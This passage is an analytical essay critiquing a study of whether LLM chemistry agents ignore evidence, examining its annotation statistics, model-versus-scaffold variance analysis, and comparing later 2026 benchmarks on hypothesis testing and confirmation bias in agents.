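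Premature commitment is rare in all three models, which is somewhat surprising because it is one of the most common complaints about agents. But a run counts only if the annotator decides that the agent refused to revise, so the measure would miss an agent that settled early without making it obvious.

Science News reports that agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. That figure is a share of all traces, many of which may not have contained any refutation, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored about three refutations in four. Comparing the traces in which evidence changed a hypothesis with those in which a contradiction went unrepaired is more informative. The shares are 41% and 23% for Claude, 21% and 24% for GPT-4o, and 13% and 8% for gpt-oss-120b. One trace can contain both patterns, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they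 do suggest that agents responded to a good part of the contradictions that the annotator found.

The 71% figure has the same problem. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it, and an agent that follows a standard workflow may never need a hypothesis that could turn out wrong.

The study also concludes that reasoning breakdowns are more prevalent than good practice in all three models, but a plain average over its own patterns shows the opposite for two of them. Excluding one pattern that the study lists under both headings, the average good pattern appears in 40% of Claude's traces and the average breakdown in 30%. For GPT-4o the averages are 40% and 29%. Breakdowns are more common only in gpt-oss-120b, at 24% versus 18%. Neither these averages nor the study's general conclusion means much, since both depend on which patterns the team chose to define.

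More worryingly, the study's own figures disagree. The text introducing its appendix on reasoning gives the rate of refutation-driven revision as 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table gives 41% and 21%. For evidence-guided test redesign, the text gives 1% or less for both models and the table gives 47% and 62%. For non-uptake, the text gives 88% for both and the table gives 81% and 77%. The text mentions only two annotated models, so it probably dates from an earlier round of annotation, before the team improved its annotation instructions to Claude. If so, changing the instructions can change the measured rate of belief revision tenfold but hardly affects the rate of non-uptake.

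### What an unused result amounts to

The share of traces with at least one unused result grows with the length of the trace. If each result independently has a 10% chance of going unused, an agent that collects 5 results will leave at least one unused in 41% of its traces (1 − 0.9⁵). An agent that collects 15 will do so in 79%, although each result is just as likely to be used.

If each result had the same 10% chance of going unused, collecting about 4 results per run would produce gpt-oss-120b's 35%, and collecting about 16 would produce Claude's 81%. So the gap between the two models could come entirely from how many results they collected. Claude did tend to make the most tool calls, and gpt-oss-120b had trouble using the tools, with malformed output in 41% of its traces. The share of individual results that went unused would be a fairer measure, because a careful agent would no longer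 increase its risk of a bad score by running an extra check.

Non-uptake is most common in workflow tasks, at 82%, although agents score close to the maximum there. The annotation rules probably explain part of this. They count every tool reply as evidence, even one that only confirms that a file exists and needs no further use. They also don't allow an edge from evidence to a test. An agent that retrieves a crystal structure and passes it straight to the next tool has plainly used it, but the graph can't record that use unless the agent also comments on the structure. If Claude drew an edge from evidence to a test anyway, the software deleted it. The rules also don't allow an edge from evidence to a final answer unless the answer also counts as a commitment.

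The graphs can also miss a change of belief that the agent doesn't state as a new hypothesis, as in the study's own example of a fixed belief. GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and needed a file that describes the forces between the atoms. It mistook a folder called SW for the file, and the simulation failed. Several messages later, it ran a script that pointed to Si.sw, a file inside that folder, so it had evidently corrected the mistake. But it never stated the correction as a new hypothesis, so the graph has no "updates" edge, and the study describes the false belief as persisting to the end.

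The example of an untested claim is debatable too. Claude's agent inferred from a spectrum that a molecule contained an acetyl group and two linked carbon units, and then requested a mass spectrum. The study objects that the agent designed no test of those groups. A chemist might well have done the same, since a molecule's mass rules out every structure with a different mass.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents lack the patterns that characterise scientific reasoning, and they take those patterns from the philosophy of science and from statistics. They did not annotate any people doing these tasks, so we don't know how chemists would score. Working scientists might also fall short, since they look up things they turn out not to need and few of them write down a judgment about each one. Annotating 20 or 30 human records under the same rules would provide a baseline for the 68%.

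The neglect of evidence is still real, as the ester run shows. Gogleva and colleagues object that audits of this kind report symptoms but cannot locate the source without knowing the true answer. In their simulated organisms, they could calculate which experiments would separate the true fault from a rival explanation. Agents ran at least one such experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of the sessions where a rival could be ruled out, but got the diagnosis right in only 30% of those. The decisive result usually came early, followed by a median of 16 more experiments. The simulation guaranteed that these results were relevant to the answer, so the 30% is much stronger evidence of a real failure than a missing edge in a graph. The figure also covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

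### Checking the annotator

Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the traces and was also one of the three models studied. It doesn't seem to have simply favoured itself, since it found unused results in more of its own traces than in those of the other models. It might still follow reasoning in its own style more easily and so label more of it. Only a second annotator from another model family could rule that out.

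The team did have three experts review Claude's annotations of 25 traces. Any two of the experts gave the same verdict on a label 92.6% of the time on average. Yet Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, came out at only 0.067, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It has a simple definition:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

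Chance agreement is high when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Two reviewers who each approved a random 96% of the labels, without reading them, would agree on 92.3% of them (0.96² + 0.04²). An observed agreement of 92.6% is barely above chance, so kappa is only about 0.04.

The study's preferred measure is a variant of kappa called PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), which sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often each reviewer says "correct". The formula then reduces to twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.85 (the study reports 0.853). PABAK is much higher than kappa here because the experts usually both said "correct" but hardly ever agreed on which labels were wrong.

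For example, one reviewer in a pair rejected about 56 of 433 edges, while the other rejected only one. Their 86.8% agreement rate implies that this edge was not among the 56. A low kappa in such a lopsided sample doesn't prove that the annotations are bad, but the reviewers clearly had different standards for what counts as a supported edge. The study also reports that the experts agreed with Claude on 95.7% of labels, more often than with one another. This is almost inevitable if most reviewers approve nearly everything Claude proposes.

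For non-uptake, the more serious problem is that these statistics cover only the labels Claude produced. Non-uptake depends on the edges it left out, and a reviewer checking a list of edges can't mark the missing ones. Claude was instructed to leave out an edge when uncertain, which made omissions more likely. That is sensible for avoiding false connections, but each omission can make a used result look unused.

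Reading in stretches may have had the same effect. Each stretch of 20 messages began 15 messages after the previous one, so no stretch contained both message 15 and message 21. If the agent used a result from message 15 in message 21, Claude could have connected them only from its own short summary of the earlier message. To find out how many edges are missing, the experts would have to annotate some traces without seeing Claude's version and compare the graphs.

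### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025. According to Science News, agents built on reasoning models have not yet been tested on the benchmark, although gpt-oss-120b is an early reasoning model. By June 2026, the documentation for *Corral*, the LamaLab software that runs the benchmark, had added descriptions of a scaffold that plans and delegates and another that reviews its own past actions, but it reported no results for later models.

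The closest substitute is *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), which tests ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. An agent has to find out which of 20 possible mechanisms governs a catalytic reaction. It can run up to five experiments, choosing the starting concentrations for each, and after every round a program reports how well each mechanism fits the data so far. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored 1,200 passages of the agents' reasoning. The team hid which model had written each passage and discarded the scores that either model gave its own work.

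The judges scored four steps separately: updating beliefs from the fits, saying how the remaining mechanisms differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting what each mechanism would produce. The stronger models did well on all four. Weaker models often managed the first two but had more trouble with designs and predictions. Two outside chemists scored 60 of the same pieces of reasoning, and their scores supported the judges' on predictions but less consistently on designs.

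These results count against the April study's argument, as Kuroki and colleagues summarise it, that failure patterns are largely uniform across models. They are consistent with Gogleva and colleagues' finding that models have trouble working out what each explanation predicts. They are weaker evidence on whether agents take up evidence unaided, because the fitting program has already calculated how well each mechanism fits the data. An agent can therefore do well at "belief update" by reading off which mechanisms fit best.

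Newer agents sometimes correct themselves in public without being told to. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. These corrections show that such agents can revise a stated belief. Judging how reliably they do so would also require a count of the false claims that nobody corrected.

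### One scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the patterns persist across scaffolds and are therefore properties of the base model. Their graphs cannot show that the patterns persist across scaffolds, because all of them come from ReAct traces, so the 68% and the other rates describe three models in one scaffold. Any evidence that changing the scaffold would make no difference has to come from the rest of the study, which compares success rates, applies a separate set of hand-assigned labels, and restarts agents partway through earlier runs.

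The team's ReAct scaffold could also lose evidence by itself, because it cut earlier tool results to 100 characters when a run's history grew too long for the model. This may have happened rarely, since each task allowed at most 40 model calls. But where it did, the agent could no longer read the full result, and the graph might still record that the agent had ignored the evidence.

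## Comparing models with scaffolds

Ríos-García and colleagues ran each of their three models in two scaffolds on the same tasks to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. One scaffold was ReAct. The other was structured tool calling, in which the model sends requests through the provider's own tool interface and doesn't have to write a thought first. Switching models changed success rates a great deal, while switching scaffolds seemed to change them very little, which is part of why the team attributes the problem to the model.

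### Where the 41.4% comes from

The study's abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold, based on a two-stage analysis.

The first stage tests the models without a scaffold. For each of the eight domains, the team wrote multiple-choice questions, some about facts and others about inference. In one inference question, a black salt gives a green solution in nitric acid and a red precipitate with a further reagent, and the model has to choose which of four statements must be true. Each domain has 20 to 29 inference questions.

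The team converted the answers into ability estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes account of how hard each question is:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak respondents. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 73% when a is 1 and to 88% when a is 2. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual right and wrong answers. Each model gets one estimate for knowledge and one for reasoning in every domain.

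The second stage is a regression that predicts how often an agent succeeds. Its inputs are the model's two abilities, the domain, the scope of the task (for example, identifying one of a few common ions or one of fifteen or more), the scaffold, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. The regression adds their contributions on the log-odds scale. The team fitted eight versions and kept the one that best predicted observations left out of the fit.

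In that version, reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the same regression, with 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, 32.5% for domain and scope, and 20.7% for the peculiarities of individual tasks. The difference hardly affects the argument, since the scaffold's share is small either way. In all eight versions, the scaffold, the tool descriptions and the type of task together account for less than 4%.

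But this variance is in whether agents succeed. An agent can succeed while ignoring a result, as often happened in the workflow tasks, or fail because it doesn't know enough chemistry, so a regression on success can't identify why agents ignore evidence.

The 41.4% also doesn't isolate reasoning as neatly as its label suggests. For each combination of domain and scope, the regression has three adjustable numbers: a baseline, a weight for knowledge and a weight for reasoning. With only three models to fit, these can reproduce almost any differences between the models, apart from a mild statistical pull towards common values. The appendix calls this component "model identity", which is more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b had the same reasoning score on the spectroscopy questions, 31%, but as ReAct agents on the spectroscopy tasks, Claude succeeded about 40% of the time and gpt-oss-120b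 3 or 4%.

Model identity includes every difference among three finished products from two companies, so the analysis can't attribute any of the 41.4% to pretraining in particular.

### The pairing of model and scaffold

The team ran every model in both scaffolds, the design that *MedicalHarness* recommends, so it could have estimated how much the results depend on particular pairings of model and scaffold. But it included no term for these pairings in any of its eight regressions, and so assumed that a scaffold helps or harms every model equally on a given task.

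The published scores contradict that assumption. The study reports success rates for 17 combinations of domain and scope, and their plain averages are:

| Average success | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 32% |

The choice of scaffold barely matters for Claude and GPT-4o, but it moves gpt-oss-120b from last place to second. When placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface, gpt-oss-120b failed every time with ReAct and succeeded every time with tool calling.

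The model accounts for 77% of the variance among these six averages, the scaffold for 5% and the pairing of the two for 18%. These shares aren't comparable with the regression's, which also cover differences between tasks. The model still matters most, but the pairing accounts for almost four times as much variance as the scaffold's average effect, and the regression has no term for the pairing.

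The jump probably comes from fewer formatting errors. ReAct requires the model to wrap its thoughts and tool calls in text tags, and gpt-oss-120b often produced malformed output. Avoiding these errors doesn't make a model take evidence more seriously, so the result does little to support the view that the scaffold causes the neglect. But it casts doubt on the annotated graphs, which all come from ReAct. Their rates for gpt-oss-120b, including its high rate of untested claims and low rate of unused results, describe an agent that could barely use its tools.

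### Labels assigned by hand

For the study, two experts hand-labelled what the agent did at each step in 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, covering both scaffolds. Their closest label to evidence non-uptake was for points where an agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information.

| Number of times the experts assigned the label | Claude, ReAct | Claude, tool calling | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calling |
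|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats tool calls without taking in new information | 255 | 401 | 390 | 419 |
| Recognises a dead end and changes approach | 77 | 44 | 27 | 28 |
| Omits a check that was needed | 61 | 74 | 60 | 81 |
| Submits an answer without enough support | 19 | 26 | 57 | 76 |
| Asserts something invented or unjustified | 53 | 48 | 139 | 28 |
| States a plan before acting | 240 | 34 | 33 | 61 |

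Each model received almost the same total number of labels in the two scaffolds, so the counts are roughly comparable. Ríos-García and colleagues report that most labels differ more between the models than between the scaffolds. That is a fair summary, but the scaffold still matters. Claude repeated itself uninformatively 57% more often with tool calling than in ReAct, and changed approach 43% less often. The increase of 146 repetitions is slightly larger than the difference in repetitions between Claude and GPT-4o in ReAct. GPT-4o repeated itself about equally often in both scaffolds, but made five times as many unjustified assertions in ReAct as with tool calling.

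Having to write a thought after each tool reply may make Claude more likely to use the reply, which could explain its result. The labels aren't enough to confirm this. Only one expert labelled each trace, and an agent that writes less gives the expert less to label, which probably explains much of the drop in stated plans. The experts also didn't label any traces from gpt-oss-120b, the model whose success depended most on the scaffold.

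### Restarting agents partway through a run

The team's other experiment started agents partway through an earlier run. The researchers chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, ran each one 15 times and stored the traces. They then started new runs with part of a stored trace already in the agent's history, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. Software repeated each tool call so that the results were real, and the agent continued as if it had done the earlier work itself.

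When the agent had to build a machine-learning pipeline, giving it one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate, and steps from a failed run did little harm. In spectroscopy, ion identification and chemical synthesis planning, the success rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole trace of a successful run. In spectroscopy and ion identification, nearly complete traces from failed runs reduced the success rate to 12% or less.

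Ríos-García and colleagues call this an extreme form of scaffolding. They argue that if even a successful agent's own first steps don't help, better prompts and orchestration won't either. But judging by the study's examples, the first steps in spectroscopy are mostly requests for spectra, which an agent would have made anyway. By the second-last step, a successful agent has usually worked out the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the hard part is in the middle of the run, where the agent interprets the results, but it doesn't test whether a scaffold could help there. Unlike steps taken from a previous run, a scaffold can also react to what the agent does next, for instance by refusing an answer that contradicts a recorded result.

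The abstract also states that the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful traces. However, the results for these runs are success rates, and an agent can succeed after such a start without using its evidence properly.

The failed traces are more relevant to belief revision. An agent that took over near the end of a failed run could in principle have noticed the error and run another test, but it seldom recovered. The team thinks this is because wrong reasoning anchors the agent. That may well be right, but in ion identification another possible explanation is that the failed run had already wasted the agent's limited volume of solution.

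### What two simple scaffolds can show

ReAct and structured tool calling differ mainly in how the model expresses an action. Both keep a plain running history without tracking hypotheses or checking an answer against earlier results. Both also cut old tool results when the history grows too long, so comparing them won't show whether this contributes to agents ignoring evidence.

The study's limitations section acknowledges most of this. The study excludes scaffolds that plan before acting, summarise or retrieve earlier material, or divide the work among several agents, and it describes its scores as showing what minimal scaffolds achieve. The statement that scaffold engineering can't repair the faults is much broader than a finding about minimal scaffolds.

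Comparing a wider range of scaffolds can give a very different result. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models write scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer four sets of questions about what people in a story or scene believe and want. Each model that wrote a scaffold could practise on 5% of the questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a scaffold, and the best scaffold raised that to 91%.

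The best scaffolds sorted the questions by type, enforced the answer format and moved much of the reasoning into ordinary program code. GPT-5.4-mini itself didn't become better at reasoning. This still fixes the problem for anyone who needs correct answers, but it is little help in understanding how the model itself handles evidence.

### Scaffolds that keep a record of beliefs

A scaffold meant to stop an agent from ignoring evidence would have to keep the agent's hypotheses and results in view. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes one, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability, which it can change only by attaching a piece of evidence. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported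 only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. Every change is recorded in a permanent log.

The test used three research questions about materials. In each, the agent had to find out which crystal structure a particular machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and why. The agent couldn't recall the answers, because nobody knows how such a model behaves until they test it.

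The comparison agent made a plan, carried it out and revised it. It used the same language model (GPT-5.5) and calculation tools as the agent with the protocol, and each agent did three runs. The comparison agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol usually updated its beliefs after getting a piece of evidence.

The zero may overstate the difference between the two agents. The planning agent had no registry, so GPT-5.5 searched its free text for belief updates, whereas with the protocol any attachment that changed a probability counted automatically. The planning agent may have updated its beliefs without recording the change in its text. The agent with the protocol also received a prompt about handling hypotheses, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the registry. Takahara and Mizoguchi also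 didn't compare the quality of the two agents' answers.

The logs show that GPT-5.5 can revise its stated beliefs in both directions when a scaffold requires it to state them. In one run it raised a hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83 and lowered another, a textbook explanation, from 0.50 to 0.14. The logs don't show whether these changes were the right size. The model, not the software, chooses each new probability. When the agent lowered one hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16, it treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, but there is no independent figure to compare this with.

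The agent also never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that it may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. If the second explanation is right, the registry records premature commitment but does not prevent it.

Weaker models used the protocol less well. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of them. It failed to use evidence even in a scaffold designed to prevent that failure, which supports the view that the model matters. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree that a scaffold is no substitute for a capable model.

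Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, do compare the quality of answers. Their scaffold has the agent write each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, arrows showing which variable affects which, and equations for the effects. Such a model gives a definite prediction for any experiment. The agent maintains several of them at once and goes through a cycle:

1. It chooses the experiment on which the competing hypotheses disagree most.
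2. It records each hypothesis's prediction before seeing the result.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and describes any pattern in the errors.
4. It edits the hypotheses to remove those errors.
5. It checks the edited versions against all earlier results and discards those that no longer fit.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the first step is to look for results with a likelihood ratio far from 1. The last step is to bring all earlier results back into use, however long ago the agent obtained them.

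The main test was a set of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, which agents had to discover by experiment. All the methods used the same basic agent and had the same budget for experiments. The scores below are for how well the agent explained the law:

| Explanation score | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 39.8% | 51.6% |
| Best of four rival methods | 36.6% | 51.3% |
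| EvoSCM | 65.3% | 75.1% |

EvoSCM also reduced GPT-5.5's prediction error about a hundredfold, with fewer experiments. On a second benchmark, agents had to reconstruct networks of genes that regulate one another. With EvoSCM, GPT-5.6 Luna reconstructed 77% of the networks exactly, up from 19%.

GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM did better than GPT-5.5 without it. By the same calculation as before, the scaffold accounts for 84% of the variance among the four scores for the basic agent and EvoSCM, and the model for 16%. The split is so different from April's because the two models here are closely related and the scaffolds are very different.

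All four rival methods, including one that rewrites the agent's prompts and another that stores lessons from earlier reasoning, scored below the basic agent on explanation with both models, so an elaborate scaffold does not always help.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of EvoSCM, running on GPT-5.5, to find out which mattered. Replacing the causal models with ordinary text cut the score from 75.1% to 48.2%, and choosing experiments at random cut it to 47.5%. Both scores are below the basic agent's 51.6%. Letting the agent rewrite its causal models freely, without the rules for targeted revision, lowered the score only to 70.7%. So most of the gain came from exact predictions and well-chosen experiments, and little from rules about how to revise. This fits Gogleva and colleagues' finding that models interpret a result well once they know what each hypothesis predicts.

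The scaffold may therefore have made the evidence easier to use without making the models more likely to use it. Zhao and colleagues didn't count unused results, so their study doesn't show whether the models ignored evidence less often. But performance improved greatly with the same models, which contradicts the idea that better scaffolds can add little in hypothesis-driven work, at least in simulations. Laboratory data are noisier, and researchers there have no known law to check a hypothesis against.

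The language model still mattered, however. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, scored 30.7% on the physics worlds by itself and 48.9% with causal models it developed in EvoSCM. With causal models developed by the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 74.0%. The same scaffold evidently produces better hypotheses when a better model runs in it.

### Scaffolds that made little difference

*UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against fixing the problem through the scaffold. It places agents in a simulated world where they first learn a false theory that fits the opening examples perfectly. According to the theory, each visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. In fact, several objects may be the same hidden individual, which can act through only one of them at a time. An agent has 200 actions to discover this from instrument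 readings in five parts of the simulated world.

The agent can make 18 findings in the world. It gets credit for one only if it has obtained the necessary evidence and written the right inference in its notes. Another language model checks the notes. Its verdicts agreed well with those of three experts, with a kappa of 0.88 on whether the notes stated an inference.

Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played in a basic loop that kept all their evidence available. In the hardest version of the world, they obtained the evidence for 5.0 findings on average but earned credit for only 2.9. They therefore wrote no inference from about two-fifths of the evidence, although they may have drawn some inferences without writing them down. Unlike the graphs of the April study, this count includes only evidence that the designers knew to be relevant.

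Five of the models also played with three scaffolds added to the loop. "Self-critique" regularly rewrote a summary of the agent's best explanation, the open puzzles and the beliefs that the evidence contradicted. "Falsification" kept rival explanations with their predictions and prioritised tests that could refute an explanation. "Evolution" produced variations on candidate explanations and kept those that best reproduced past events.

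| Scaffold | Extra findings out of 18 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | +0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
| Falsification | +0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
| Evolution | +0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

All three intervals include zero, but they also include gains of about half a finding. That would be a noticeable improvement on a baseline of around three, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With falsification, the agents ran more tests but learned little more from them. The number of runs with no intervention fell from 18 of 39 in the basic loop to 5 of 39 with falsification.

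Differences between the models were far larger. In the hardest version, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 0.6 findings and Claude Opus 5 averaged 6.7. This supports the April study's conclusion better than that study's own regression does, because these scaffolds differ in substance and two of them directly target contradicted beliefs.

The agents had more trouble finding the right concepts than giving up the false theory. When they had to work out the concepts for themselves, they rejected the theory's central assumption in 46% of runs on average, but in the basic loop none of the eleven models ever proposed the hidden individuals. When Li and colleagues supplied a document that described the true law in general terms, the agents made about three times as many interventions and gained one finding on average (interval 0.8 to 1.2). That is about four times the gain from any of the scaffolds, though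 the document supplied knowledge as well as structure.

EvoSCM may have helped so much, and these scaffolds so little, because EvoSCM starts with a fixed list of observable variables and the agent has to work out how they are related. In *UltraDiscovery*, the agent has to invent the variables. A scaffold can compare predictions with results only after someone has found a way to express the right hypothesis. Running EvoSCM in the *UltraDiscovery* world would test this explanation.

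Li and colleagues also tried two commercial combinations, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. They averaged 7.6 and 7.1 findings, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. In five of its eight runs without the document, Claude Fable 5.1 also replaced the theory's variables, which no model in the basic loop had done. Most of the advantage may come from the models rather than the scaffolds, because Claude Opus 5 averaged about 6.7 findings in the basic loop over a larger set of runs. To find out, Li and colleagues would have to run Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the basic loop too.

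## Experiments on how agents look for evidence

Several experiments from 2026 fix the question and the available evidence, then change one thing, such as the order of the search results or a hint from the user. Because the experimenters know which observations matter, they can distinguish an agent that never looked at the evidence from one that looked at it and carried on as before. Comparing success rates across models and scaffolds shows which of them changes the outcome, but not which of these failures occurred.

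### A number game with hidden rules

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play Wason's 2, 4, 6 game with 16 other rules. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it states its best guess at the rule and then proposes three more numbers. Software reports whether the numbers fit, but never whether the guess is right. The team counts a game as solved if the model states the correct rule at any point.

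Suppose the first numbers are 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three must be even. A player guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. Both tests are compatible with the guess, meaning they would get a "yes" if it were right. But they also get a "yes" under the true rule, so the player has learned nothing about which rule is right.

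Another player with the same guess tries 2, 4, 6. This test is incompatible with the guess, so the answer should be "no" if the guess is right. The answer is "yes", so the guess must be wrong, and the player can move on to "all even". It might then try 2, 4, 5, which is incompatible with the new guess, and get a "no".

Jhaveri and colleagues measure confirmation bias by dividing the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. With an ordinary prompt, every model scored below 1, so all of them mostly proposed numbers that they expected to fit. Eight models played 80 games each. Three of them, from the Qwen3 family, played once answering immediately and once writing out their reasoning first, which makes eleven settings. Some of the results were:

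| Ordinary prompt | Games solved | Solved with the opening guess | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, immediate answers | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B, immediate answers | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

GPT-4o solved 11% of its games, all with its opening guess, before it had tested anything. In the remaining games, it ran repeated tests but never found the right rule. This is a clear case of wasted evidence, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

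The Qwen3 results fit less well with the idea that confirmation bias explains failure. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Excluding lucky opening guesses, the share of games it solved by testing rose from 10% to 26%. With reasoning, the model's tests were more one-sided, but it learned more from the answers. The two smaller Qwen3 models show the same pattern. Both modes use the same parameters, so the difference comes only from whether the model writes out its reasoning.

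The team also tried two prompts from studies of people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the example, construct numbers with the opposite feature and see whether they still fit. In "Dual goal", they told it that there are two kinds of triple, DAX and MED, and that it must find the rule for each. Average success rose from 42% to 56% with these prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78%, the highest score in the study.

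That average covers only the six settings in which models reasoned before answering. In the other five, the models solved 19% of games with the ordinary prompt, 25% with "think in opposites" and 13% with "dual goal". Models seem to need some reasoning before they answer in order to apply advice about strategy. The advice also doesn't suit every rule. With "dual goal", Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 of 15 games about the signs of the numbers, up from 6, but only 8 of 15 about odd and even numbers, down from 13.

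### When a compatible test is the right one

Psychologists had questioned this way of measuring bias long before anyone applied it to language models. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what researchers call confirmation bias is a general habit of checking cases where one expects a "yes". They call it the positive test strategy and consider it a good rule of thumb in many situations. Whether it can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Take the guess "each number is two more than the last":

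| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | too narrow | only incompatible ones, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | only compatible ones, such as 1, 3, 5 |
| Any three even numbers | partly overlapping | both kinds, such as 1, 3, 5 or 4, 6, 2 |

Wason deliberately chose a rule for which people's guesses would be too narrow. In the game that starts with 12, −36, −36, the guess and the rule partly overlap. The first player could have tried 3, 5, 5, which fits its guess, and the answer "no" would have refuted that guess. Its mistake was to keep choosing even numbers. The ratio that Jhaveri and colleagues use would count 3, 5, 5 as a sign of confirmation bias, although it is an excellent test.

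The "dual goal" prompt comes from an experiment that supports the objection, published by Ryan Tweney and colleagues in 1980. The participants did much better at Wason's task, but according to Klayman and Ha, the participants ran even fewer incompatible tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and looked for examples of each.

Judging a test therefore requires knowing how the current guess relates to the rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tracks this relation in a word version of the game. The player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and has to discover that the hidden category is "animal" by proposing other sets of three. The examples all come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so the first guess is usually too narrow. Another model labelled the relation at every turn, and for nearly all of the 12 models tested,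 the guess was too narrow more than half the time.

Incompatible tests were therefore usually the right choice, and the models that ran more of them did better. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were compatible with its guess. Among models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were compatible, and the best of these models solved 41% of its games. The reasoning models that did well sought refutation more than the others, which is the reverse of what happened with Qwen3. But Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different products, so their result may reflect other differences in how developers trained the models.

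Testing strategy doesn't explain all the failures. In the games they lost, models more often held guesses that only partly overlapped with the true category. In 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games, at least one guess was about the words themselves, such as "all the names start with the same letter". Even careful tests of a spelling rule may not lead a player to a category like "animal".

A side experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues also suggests that finding the right hypothesis is much of the difficulty. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 candidate rules, said all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Qwen3-8B, which had solved 21% of the ordinary games, now solved 69%. Some of that is luck, since a player that named five different rules at random would hit the right one 42% of the time. "Think in opposites" made Qwen3-14B seek refutation more often, raising its ratio of incompatible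 to compatible tests from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%, although four tests don't leave much room for improvement.

Models may also favour hypotheses that predict an effect when they work on real science. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models generate hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own papers, and 6,749 scientists took part in rating the hypotheses. Every model proposed far less often than people did that an expected effect was absent. An agent that rarely considers this possibility will often lack a rival explanation to test against the one it prefers.

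### Training the habit into the model

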